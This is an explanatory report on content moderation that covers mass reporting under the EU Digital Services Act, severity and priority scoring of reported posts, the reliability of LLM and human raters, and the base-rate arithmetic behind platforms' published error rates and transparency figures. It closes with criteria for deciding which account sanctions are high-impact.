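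Each method has gaps. In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), some respondents wanted platforms to verify that every report comes from a human. That might stop a script like the one aimed at TikTok, but Gleicher notes that the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. Looking for identical wording may also become less useful, because an LLM can easily write the same false complaint in a hundred different ways. *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, warns that people increasingly use AI to exploit legal reporting systems, including copyright notices.

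Coordinated reports can still be true. If the team-mate is afraid and asks his friends to report the post, their reports will arrive together and concern the same target. The platform can count them as one when it estimates the probability of a threat, but it still has to review the post.

### Repeated unfounded notices

Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform can temporarily stop processing legal notices from someone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones and continues after a warning.

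The rule is poorly suited to mass reporting. The nine rival supporters sent one report each, so none of them did so frequently, and the post looks enough like a threat that a notice about it would hardly be manifestly unfounded. The rule works better against one person who sends the same baseless notice every week.

Platforms rarely report using this sanction. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of platforms' transparency reports, counts 438 suspensions for unfounded notices on very large platforms in the second half of 2025, compared with 827,144 for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content. Suspensions for unfounded appeals were also far more common than those for unfounded notices. The 438 figure comes from this one analysis and depends on what the platforms chose to count. Platforms published the first reports in a common EU format in February 2026 and newer ones in August,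 according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

Meta had no figures to report on unfounded notices for Instagram in the first half of 2025. Mass reporting may still be common despite such low numbers, because the sanction covers notices of illegal content, whereas the Vietnamese network used Facebook's ordinary tools for reporting abuse.

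## Proposing how severe a case is

If "You are finished on Saturday" is a real threat, a moderator needs to see it before Saturday. Grouping the twelve reports does not ensure that, so software can also propose a severity level, which a moderator may change. But "severity" can mean several things, and a platform that confuses them may review the wrong case first or punish someone too heavily.

### Five separate questions

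A platform needs to ask five questions about a reported post:

- How likely is it to break a rule?
- How much harm would it do if it does?
- How far is it spreading?
- How soon does someone need to look at it?
- How heavy should any sanction be?

The answer to one question does not settle any of the others.

| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Likelihood and harm | An advert posted 200 times is almost certainly spam but does little harm, while an improbable threat could end in an assault. |
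| Likelihood and spread | A joke that breaks no rule can reach a million people. |
| Likelihood and urgency | A slur on an abandoned page is a clear violation that can wait, while a doubtful threat about tonight cannot. |
| Likelihood and sanction | A platform can be certain that someone posted a mild insult and still send only a warning. |
| Harm and spread | A blackmail message has one reader and may ruin that person's life. |
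| Harm and urgency | Two threats may be equally dangerous, but one concerns tonight and the other next month. |
| Harm and sanction | Footage of a killing may distress viewers equally whether a user shares it to condemn the killing or to celebrate it, but only the second user may deserve a ban. |
| Spread and urgency | A live video of a suicide attempt needs a response at once, even with two people watching. |
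| Spread and sanction | An insult gains a huge audience if a celebrity shares it, but its author is no more to blame. |
| Urgency and sanction | Someone who posts that they are about to hurt themselves needs help within minutes and no punishment. |

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that other professions also rank cases by different criteria. US courts give a heavier sentence for a planned killing than for a reckless one. Police dispatchers give each call a priority code, which sets how quickly an officer must respond. A platform needs both kinds of ranking, one to set sanctions and one to order the queue.

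Vahed, Goanta and colleagues (2024) found in *Moral judgment of objectionable online content* that people treat reporting and punishing as different decisions. They showed 294 social media users in the EU a series of images, each with a note saying that the poster liked or disliked it. Participants could report the image and choose a ban for the poster, from none to permanent. Telling half of them that they were moderators affected what they reported but not how they punished. Participants also objected more to a morally negative image if the poster liked it. The researchers had left out the most graphic images, so the results may not hold for the worst content.

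Research on severity sometimes combines the questions. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of content. Participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two:

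severity = (average fine + average removal spending) / 2.

Severity is the average of what people would pay to remove content and what they would fine for it, so content they would pay 100 to remove but would not fine gets the same score, 50, as content they would pay 50 to remove and fine 50. A platform could use this average to compare broad types of content, but not to decide whom to punish.

### How platforms rank their queues

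Meta (2024) ranks its queue by three criteria. One is severity, which it defines as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. That definition leaves out the amount of harm, so it does not distinguish a post that will probably annoy someone from one that will probably get someone killed. Another criterion, virality, is how quickly people are sharing the content, which is more useful here than past views. If ten million people saw a post last year and nobody sees it now, removing it prevents little further harm.

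The UK regulator proposes similar criteria in Ofcom's *draft consolidated version of u2u code*, a June 2026 draft for user-to-user services that was not yet in force. Large services, and those with several kinds of risk, should have a policy on which content to review first. It should consider at least these factors:

- how to keep down the number of UK users who encounter the illegal item
- how severe the harm could be, including harm to children
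- how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it

Neither Meta nor Ofcom lists a deadline as a separate factor, although the Saturday post has one. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), the median time to act on a legal notice was 29.0 hours, or 10.3 hours if a trusted flagger sent it. If a team-mate sends a notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 29-hour wait ends at 11 p.m. on Saturday, probably after the match. A platform can avoid this by recording each case's deadline and moving the case forward if its turn would come too late.

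Sometimes reviewers should start with the cases that are least likely to be violations. Ofcom's draft says that when software takes down images that match known child abuse material, people should check a proportion of the matches, starting with likely false positives. Because the images are already down, the reviewers' job is to find wrongful removals.

### A worked example

A simple way to combine three of the factors is to multiply them:

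priority = probability × harm × reach.

In this invented example, the harm scale runs from 1 to 10 and the reach scale from 1 to 5.

| Case | Probability of a violation | Harm | Reach | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat | 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Widely seen insult | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Spam | 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 4.75 |

The threat comes first even though it is the least certain case. This order suits a review queue, because a review takes a few minutes and could prevent an assault, but it would be wrong for sanctions. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 70 of every 100 such "threats" are harmless, and a platform that banned people by priority score would ban those 70 authors before any spammer. The Saturday post, with a probability of 0.71, a harm of 9 and a reach of 1, scores 6.39 and goes ahead of all three.

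The order depends heavily on the harm numbers. If the possible threat had a harm of 8, it would tie with the insult at 4.8, and with a harm of 7 it would come last at 4.2. Multiplying also makes sense only if a harm of 9 means nine times as much harm as a harm of 1, which is not how ordinary rating scales work.

Jiang and colleagues show that the choice of scale changes how far apart severity ratings are. On a five-point scale of how upsetting content was, US participants gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. When participants could name any sum of money, the ratio was almost 15 to 1. That figure is rough because some participants named absurd sums, including a fine of 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, and the researchers capped and rescaled the answers, but the five-point scale clearly compressed the differences.

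Suppose the threat above gets the 4.68 rating and the spam the 2.48. The threat then scores 0.3 × 4.68 × 2 = 2.8 and the spam 0.95 × 2.48 × 5 = 11.8, so moderators would see the spam first. With harm values of 15 and 1 instead, the threat scores 9 and the spam 4.75, so moderators would see the threat first. A platform that collects ratings from 1 to 5 should convert them into harm values before multiplying.

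Reach causes another problem. A threat in a private message has the lowest possible reach, yet the person it targets may be in as much danger as if it were public. One expert told Scheuerman and colleagues that victims of sexual blackmail often don't know whom to turn to because it happens in private. A better formula would count the harm to the target separately:

priority = probability × (harm to the target + harm per viewer × expected future viewers).

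A private threat then keeps its full weight, and a viral post still moves up as its audience grows. However, the platform has to choose more numbers and can get them wrong.

### What a severity scale needs

Moderators and models need definitions of the levels and examples of each. A short scale for harm might look like this:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuisance | The same advert posted 200 times |
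| 2 | Distress that is likely to pass | An insult about a bad match |
| 3 | Serious or lasting harm | A home address published so that strangers will harass someone |
| 4 | Danger to life or safety | A plan to attack a named person |
| Cannot tell | The level depends on missing facts | "You are finished on Saturday" |

A platform should not assign levels by rule heading alone, because harm varies greatly within one heading. Harassment can be a single rude comment or a campaign of death threats. Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 40 experts and 12 other social media users, who judged harm to be more severe if, for example, the target was vulnerable or many people joined in. Their judgments did not depend on how common the type of content was. Facebook partly funded the study, and most of the experts worked on content policy or moderation at two companies.

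More levels do not necessarily make a scale more precise. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, such as whether the comment dehumanised people or called for violence. For each question, the researchers modelled the choice between level *k* and the level below it:

ln(*p*<sub>k</sub> / *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>.

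Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater chooses level *k*, θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question. α is the rater's reluctance to find hate, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the added difficulty of reaching level *k*. On a scale that works, τ<sub>k</sub> rises from one level to the next, but its values were out of order for the models' answers about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

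Yet the models agreed well with each other on the violence question, with a score of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Raters can all misuse the levels in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that the levels work. People had struggled with the genocide question too, and it was reduced to two levels in the original dataset.

An AI that cannot tell how severe a case is should give the possible levels instead of a number between them. The Saturday post is level 4 if it is a threat of violence and perhaps level 2 if it is bullying, so a 3 would describe neither. "2 or 4, depending on what happens on Saturday" is more useful to a moderator because it shows which fact to check. Until someone checks, the platform can queue the case as a 4, since a mistake would only mean reviewing it early.

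The platform also needs to record every change of rank, with the old level, the new level, the time, the reason, and the person or program responsible. If a moderator lowers the post to 2 after finding the fixture list, a colleague who later receives a thirteenth report can see why it was lowered. The log should also cover changes to the scale itself, because a manager who lowers a whole category during a busy week affects far more cases than any one moderator does.

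### How far people and models agree

People tend to agree on which cases are worse, but not on how bad each one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of prompts that could lead chatbots to harm disabled people, agreement on measures of severity was only 0.43 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. Even so, the annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests moderators may do better comparing a new case with agreed examples than choosing a number from memory.

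Even the order of severity can differ between countries. Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed most about the best and worst content and least about the middle. For 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. For depictions of self-injury, the gap was 45 places. The samples were small, with about 100 ratings per type in each country, but a single worldwide scale probably puts some cases in an order that local users would reject.

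In the interviews by Scheuerman and colleagues, industry experts tended to rank the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as more severe than ordinary users did. Some participants thought that viewers could choose whether to act on such posts. A platform that based its scale on a public survey might therefore rank this content too low.

Models can reproduce the human ranking of comments fairly well. The scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the nine LLMs' answers had a correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. But all nine models identified signs of hate more readily than the median person and less readily endorsed the most severe descriptions, such as violence and genocide. The researchers' reading of the largest disagreements suggests that models interpret those descriptions more literally. That would be a weakness in judging the Saturday post, which does not mention violence.

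The models' ratings also depended on things that should not matter. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give high ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, the odds of choosing a higher level over the one below fell by about 46%. All nine models were also more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted, and most were less likely than predicted to rate comments about gay people as hateful. Two equally severe reports could therefore get different places in the queue because the posts target different groups.

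Asking several models may not solve this. In *StereoTales* (2026), LLMs that rated the harmfulness of stereotypes agreed with one another more than people did, but they avoided the highest ratings. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated some groups of items about a point lower than people did, while several OpenAI models came close to the human average. A platform that changes its model may therefore reorder its queue unintentionally.

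High percentages of agreement can also mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM gave severity scores to 100 counselling dialogues, and the researchers counted every score of 2 or more as harmful. The result matched experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the model and an expert each call 90% of dialogues harmful, they will agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33. The experts also answered only "harmful" or "not harmful", so the test cannot show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5.

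### Cases that nobody reaches

Critics can object that ranking is itself a decision, because moderators may never reach the cases at the bottom. If 1,200 cases arrive every day and moderators can review only the 1,000 ranked highest, about 200 a day go unread, or 6,000 a month. Whatever the legal status of a priority score, the platform has in effect rejected those reports without telling anyone.

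Reviewing cases in order of arrival would not remove the shortage. After a month, the backlog would still be 6,000 cases, and a new report would take six days to reach a moderator. Meta defends its ranking by saying that reviewers used to spend too much time on reports about minor or clearly harmless content.

The stronger part of the objection concerns errors that nobody discovers. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) proposes that moderators review posts that a model classes as illegal, harmful or potentially harmful, but not those it classes as harmless, because reading everything would exhaust them. If the model classes a veiled call for help as harmless, no moderator will correct it. Such mistakes can also recur, because a system trained on reviewers' decisions, as Meta's is, gets no corrections from cases that reviewers never see.

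One reply is that platforms should sample low-ranked cases at random, just as they can sample automatically closed reports. Suppose moderators check 300 of the 6,000 and find nothing serious. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true share of serious cases, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 1%, so up to 60 of the 6,000 could still be serious. If moderators do find serious cases, the platform can look for similar ones and raise their rank. It can also take larger samples where its model is known to be weak, such as cases involving coded threats or less common languages.

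Sampling helps the platform estimate how often the model ranks real threats too low, but it does less to protect the people threatened. Each of the 6,000 cases has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so a real threat that the model has ranked too low will probably stay unread. The platform can also raise a case's priority the longer it waits, but as long as 1,200 cases arrive and moderators can review only 1,000, this only changes which cases go unreviewed.

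Ofcom's draft lets a service decide what to review first, but says it should review any content it has reason to suspect is illegal. The draft also says that services should have enough resources to meet their own targets for speed and accuracy. A service that cannot keep up with reports that concern only its own rules could close some of them, tell the people who made them, and let them ask for a review.

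## What an error rate measures

Every published error rate depends on someone's judgment of which posts broke the rules, and platforms differ in the standards they use and the kinds of posts they judge.

### Error against what?

A moderation decision can be right or wrong by three standards:

- the platform's own policy
- the law of a particular country
- the judgment of informed people who know the context

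Suppose a platform bans any caption that a stranger could read as setting a day for violence, even if it is a joke. Removing "You are finished on Saturday", a joke about a match, is correct under that policy. The joke is legal in a country that punishes threats only if the speaker meant to frighten someone, and the team-mates, who know about the match, would call the removal a mistake. An auditor would record a correct action if they checked the removal against the policy, but a false positive if they asked the team.

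Local law and platform policy often differ in practice. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company restricted more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025 because of local laws, although they broke none of its own rules. Some countries require Meta to restrict such items automatically and at scale.

The order in which a platform applies the standards also affects its figures. When someone sends Instagram a legal notice, Meta first checks the content against its own policies, and considers the law only if the policies allow the content. In the first half of 2025, 86,886 notices led to removal for breaking a policy and 2,019 to a restriction for illegality. Many of the 86,886 may also have concerned illegal content, but nobody had to decide that, so the figures don't measure how well the senders or Meta recognise illegal content.

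The judgment of informed people is the hardest standard to apply, because no list of correct answers exists. Researchers usually rely on labels from annotators, which can be wrong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that score text for hate speech. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the apparent errors. They judged that 10% of the apparent false positives from OpenAI's service were hateful, and they were unsure about another 13%. Across the five services, they considered 7% to 12% of the apparent misses harmless. The two agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.6, even after setting aside the cases that either found unclear.

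### Why rare violations lower precision

Suppose a system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. The table shows the results of checking a million items.

| | 1% of items violate | 20% of items violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Violations flagged | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| Harmless items flagged | 19,800 | 16,000 |
| Precision | 31% | 92% |

The system is equally good in both columns. Its precision is lower in the first because there are so many more harmless items than violations that even 2% of them outnumber the violations it catches. In general,

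precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)),

where *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, and π is the share of items that violate the rules.

A classifier that works well on reported posts, many of which are violations, may perform badly on all uploads, where violations are rarer. If a platform measured 92% precision in its report queue and then used the same classifier to screen all new uploads and remove violations, it could make more wrongful removals than correct ones.

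Accuracy, the share of all items that a system handles correctly, is even less informative when violations are rare. In the 1% case the system is 97.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

### Auditing a random sample

To measure precision, a platform can draw a random sample of its removals and have skilled reviewers judge each one again without seeing the first decision. If they agree with 380 out of 400, the estimated precision is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

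Recall is harder to measure because the platform has to look for violations among the items it left up. In the 1% example, the system leaves up 971,200 items, of which 1,000 are violations. A random sample of 1,000 of those items would contain about one violation.

Meta audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers, and compares them with its expectations for policy enforcement. Before launching a new automated tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and human reviewers assess what it would have done. These checks measure error against Meta's policy, so a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct.

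Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now has an LLM label its samples. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for more than a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content:

prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items.

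The system first draws a random sample in which items with many views and high risk scores have a better chance of selection. This raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. The LLM then labels each item using a written policy that experts have reviewed. Finally, the system corrects for the uneven sampling. If two posts have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to enter the sample, the more likely one counts a tenth as much as the other in the estimate.

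The LLM's own errors distort the result. If it recognises a share *r* of violations and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless items, then

measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence).

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the truth, because the false positives outnumber the violations the LLM recognises. Rearranging the equation removes the bias:

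true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The correction works only if the platform knows *f* precisely. If it estimated *f* at 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the corrected figure would be about 0.04%, less than half the true prevalence. To estimate such a small *f*, people have to check many thousands of harmless items. Dobi and colleagues draw these items the same way as the main sample, because the LLM may make more mistakes on widely seen or risky content. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when, for example, *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

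The researchers also compared LLMs with a single review by a trained non-expert, treating experts' labels as correct. In one policy area, a majority vote of three LLM labels had 3.7 points higher precision than the single review but 5.0 points lower recall. In another, both measures were within a point of the single review's. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored higher than the single review on both measures in both areas. Individual models varied widely. In the first area, Claude Opus 4.6 had 14 points lower recall than the single review, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4 points higher. The researchers, who work for Pinterest, report only the differences between scores, so outsiders cannot tell how good the single review was.

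Pinterest keeps the labelling LLM separate from the models that enforce its rules, and the labels never lead to action against a post or user. If the same LLM moderated and audited posts, it could misclassify the Saturday post as a threat, remove it, and then repeat the error in the audit and count the removal as correct.

A change in labelling can also look like a change in the platform's content. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. It attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta will also use AI in measuring prevalence for its next reports, so readers will need to know which changes come from the new method.

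### What platforms publish

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025, the first period under the common EU format. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other three.

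| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
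| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

If a platform measured all three figures on the same set of items, they determine what share of that set were violations:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1/precision − 1)).

The results are rough because the platforms rounded their figures, but the differences are too large for rounding to explain. If TikTok's figures come from one set, about 96% of the items in it were violations, and a system that removed everything would have had 96% precision. TikTok's 97.6% precision would then reveal little about how often it removes harmless posts among ordinary uploads. Facebook's 96% precision would be more impressive, since at most about 1% of its items were violations, but Facebook also reported missing almost half of them.

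YouTube's figures for user content imply that about 1.1% of the items counted were violations. A system that removed nothing would have had the same 98.9% accuracy, and YouTube's system, with a recall of 0.15%, came close to removing nothing. A recall that low, about 3 violations caught in every 2,000, is hard to believe, and YouTube may have counted something unusual as a miss. The earlier figure from Ofcom, that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed, doesn't contradict the low recall because it excludes violations that nobody removed.

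Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set. Precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply accuracy of at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. Averaging may explain the mismatch, since Snapchat reported its figures country by country. TikTok and YouTube did too, which also makes their implied shares less certain. Snapchat's owner, Snap, issued a second version of its report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), about a month after the first.

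Meta also publishes a figure with a very different denominator. It says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If the total was 200 billion, that means fewer than 200 million wrongful removals, and the real number may be much lower. Meta presents the figure as data on enforcement precision, but precision also depends on the total number of removals. A platform that wrongly removes 0.1% of all content has a precision of 90% if it removes 1% of content in total, but only 50% if it removes 0.2%.

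A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period, while the mistake rate otherwise stayed steady.

Meta also reports an automation overturn rate, which is the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. It differs from the share of appeals that succeed because most people never appeal. Meta notes that some errors are never reversed and that not every reversal corrects an error.

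The start of the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much reversals depend on circumstances. In March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent many reviewers home and relied more on automation. YouTube chose to accept more wrongful removals rather than leave harmful videos up, and its removals and reinstatements both rose sharply over the following months. Facebook removed less content about suicide and self-injury, where it relied more on human reviewers. It also had too few reviewers to handle most appeals, so it restored fewer posts, which would have made Facebook look more accurate if judged by reinstatements alone.

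### Counts that do not match

Working out how many people a platform has wronged requires both its error rate and the number of decisions it made. Under the DSA, platforms send a statement of reasons for each decision to a public EU database and publish totals in their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms.

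| Decisions in July–December 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok, own initiative | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, own initiative (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after legal notices | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after legal notices | none | 388,095 |

"Own initiative" here means enforcement of the platform's own rules without a legal notice. If YouTube's 86.4% precision applied to all such decisions, about 14% of them would be wrong, or roughly 23,000 by the database's count of decisions and about 4 million by the count in YouTube's report.

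The two sources also differ on the use of automation. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, but reported extensive automation in their transparency reports. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, although it had made them almost instantly. Anyone using the database to compare error rates for human and automated decisions would therefore misclassify many of the decisions.

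Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries but 4.67 out of 5 for its report. They suspect that separate teams may produce the two sets of figures. The report's score rates the quality of the reporting, and a platform can report its figures neatly even if its moderation is poor.

### Who bears the errors

A low average error rate can hide a much higher one for a small group. If a group writes 5% of all harmless posts, and a system wrongly flags 21% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is only 2%.

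Errors may be more common in some languages than in others. On Instagram, Meta later reversed 6.1% of automated actions on ordinary posts in Spanish, compared with 21.3% in Dutch and 22.1% in Danish. Staffing doesn't fully explain these differences. Meta lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 23 for Danish, but only one for Maltese, which had a reversal rate of 9.1%. A high reversal rate can also mean that users appeal more often or that reviewers correct more of the mistakes.

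The DSA requires accuracy figures for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. A figure for Belgium cannot show whether a system makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French. The study describes LinkedIn as reporting by language in one place and by country in another.

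Smaller websites can buy moderation from commercial services instead of building their own. In an audit between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to such services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. They used four research datasets, each with about equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows results for Civil Comments, which contains long comments with openly hateful language, and ToxiGen, which contains partly machine-written texts that express hatred indirectly.

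| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The table leaves out OpenAI because its published error rates on ToxiGen are inconsistent with its published accuracy. Amazon's service had a precision of about 92% on Civil Comments, in a set where half the comments were hateful. With the same error rates on a website where 1% of comments are hateful, its precision would be about 11%.

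The services often relied on words that name a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. To test for this reliance, the researchers changed only the word for the group in each sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences about the majority group. The effect varied by group and service. Sentences with words for Latin American people often scored lower than those with "white", and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

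A classifier can learn from its training data to treat neutral words for minority groups as signs of hate speech. In one of the test datasets, 85% of the sentences with such words were labeled "hate speech". A model trained on such data could do well by relying on the words alone. It would then miss insults that avoid those words and flag people who use them about themselves or to object to an insult. Both kinds of error would affect members of the targeted groups.

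In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a platform's own tool. AutoMod filters live chat on the streaming service Twitch, and each streamer chooses how strict it is. The researchers set up private streams where one bot posted comments from four research datasets, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod blocked.

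At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, and only 6% to 7% in two datasets of indirect hate. When 110 hateful comments that it had missed were rewritten with slurs in place of the neutral words for groups, AutoMod caught all of them.

AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow such words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear, so many of these blocks were errors by the platform's own standard. The 22% recall instead measures error against the dataset annotators' labels. In one dataset, recall fell further when the researchers also counted comments that only some annotators had found offensive.

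The test covered only English. The 20 terms were chosen to be difficult, so AutoMod probably blocks a much smaller share of ordinary harmless messages. Human moderators may also remove some of the hateful messages it misses. General LLMs given Twitch's guidelines did better on the same datasets, which suggests that some of these errors are avoidable.

In another test, the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they sent the same messages again with 100 harmless ones in between, AutoMod blocked the same 35. It apparently judged each message alone, so a reply of "See you at the match" from the team-mate would not have changed how it treated the post "You are finished on Saturday".

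## Account bans and other high-impact restrictions

If a platform decides that "You are finished on Saturday" was a threat, it can do anything from adding a warning label to calling the police. A rule that reserves serious decisions for people has to define where on that scale "serious" begins. The name of a sanction is a poor guide, because a permanent ban barely affects the operator of a spam bot, while an hour's suspension can disrupt a political campaign.

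### Five tests for high impact

Five questions help to show how much a sanction costs the user:

- Reversibility: can the platform undo both the sanction and the harm it caused?
- Duration: does it last so long that the user has to manage without the account?
- Income and contacts: does the user lose earnings, customers, friends or stored photographs?
- Stigma: does the platform accuse the user of something shameful?
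- Effects outside the platform: can the sanction affect the user's job, safety or legal position?

One clearly bad answer should be enough to classify a sanction as high-impact, because a platform that averaged the answers could miss the worst cases. For example, a referral to the police may lead to an arrest even if the user keeps their account, followers and photographs.

| Sanction | Hard to undo | Long | Income or contacts | Stigma | Outside effects | High impact? |
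|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label on a post | No | No | No | Slight | No | No |
| Removal of one post | No | No | Rarely | Slight | Rarely | Rarely |
| 30 days without livestreaming | No | Partly | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Depends |
| Hidden demotion | Partly | Often | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Depends |
| 24-hour suspension | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Slight | Sometimes | Depends |
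| Loss of advertising or creator income | Partly | Often | Yes | Slight | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent ban | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Permanent ban for alleged child exploitation | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referral to the police | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Meta's *Account Integrity* policy also lets the company disable a banned user's other accounts and accounts created to get around a ban. If the first ban was a mistake, the user may lose a business page too, and opening a new account to ask for help can look like evasion.

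Hidden demotion is hard to place on the scale because the user may not know about it. Meta demoted about 3.1 million Instagram items in the EU in the first half of 2025, almost all automatically. Excluding fact-checked posts, it received 767 complaints about some 3 million demotions, or one for every 3,900. It received about one complaint for every ten posts it removed. People probably mind a demotion less than a removal, and some of the complaints concern earlier decisions. But users complained about one in 14 demotions of fact-checked posts, which normally carry a visible label. Much of the difference may therefore come from what users can see.

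Demoting a single post is a mild sanction, but demoting all of a self-employed photographer's posts for six months could cost her as much income as a ban. She also would not know that there was anything to appeal. A platform should therefore treat a long demotion of a whole account as high-impact if the owner earns money through the account.

Even a 24-hour suspension may have effects that are impossible to undo. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated security systems took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which was holding protests against President Trump across the United States that day. According to Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account*, the coalition said its page was unavailable for about 90 minutes and that organisers regained full access only at 5:33 p.m. New York time, when much of the day was over.

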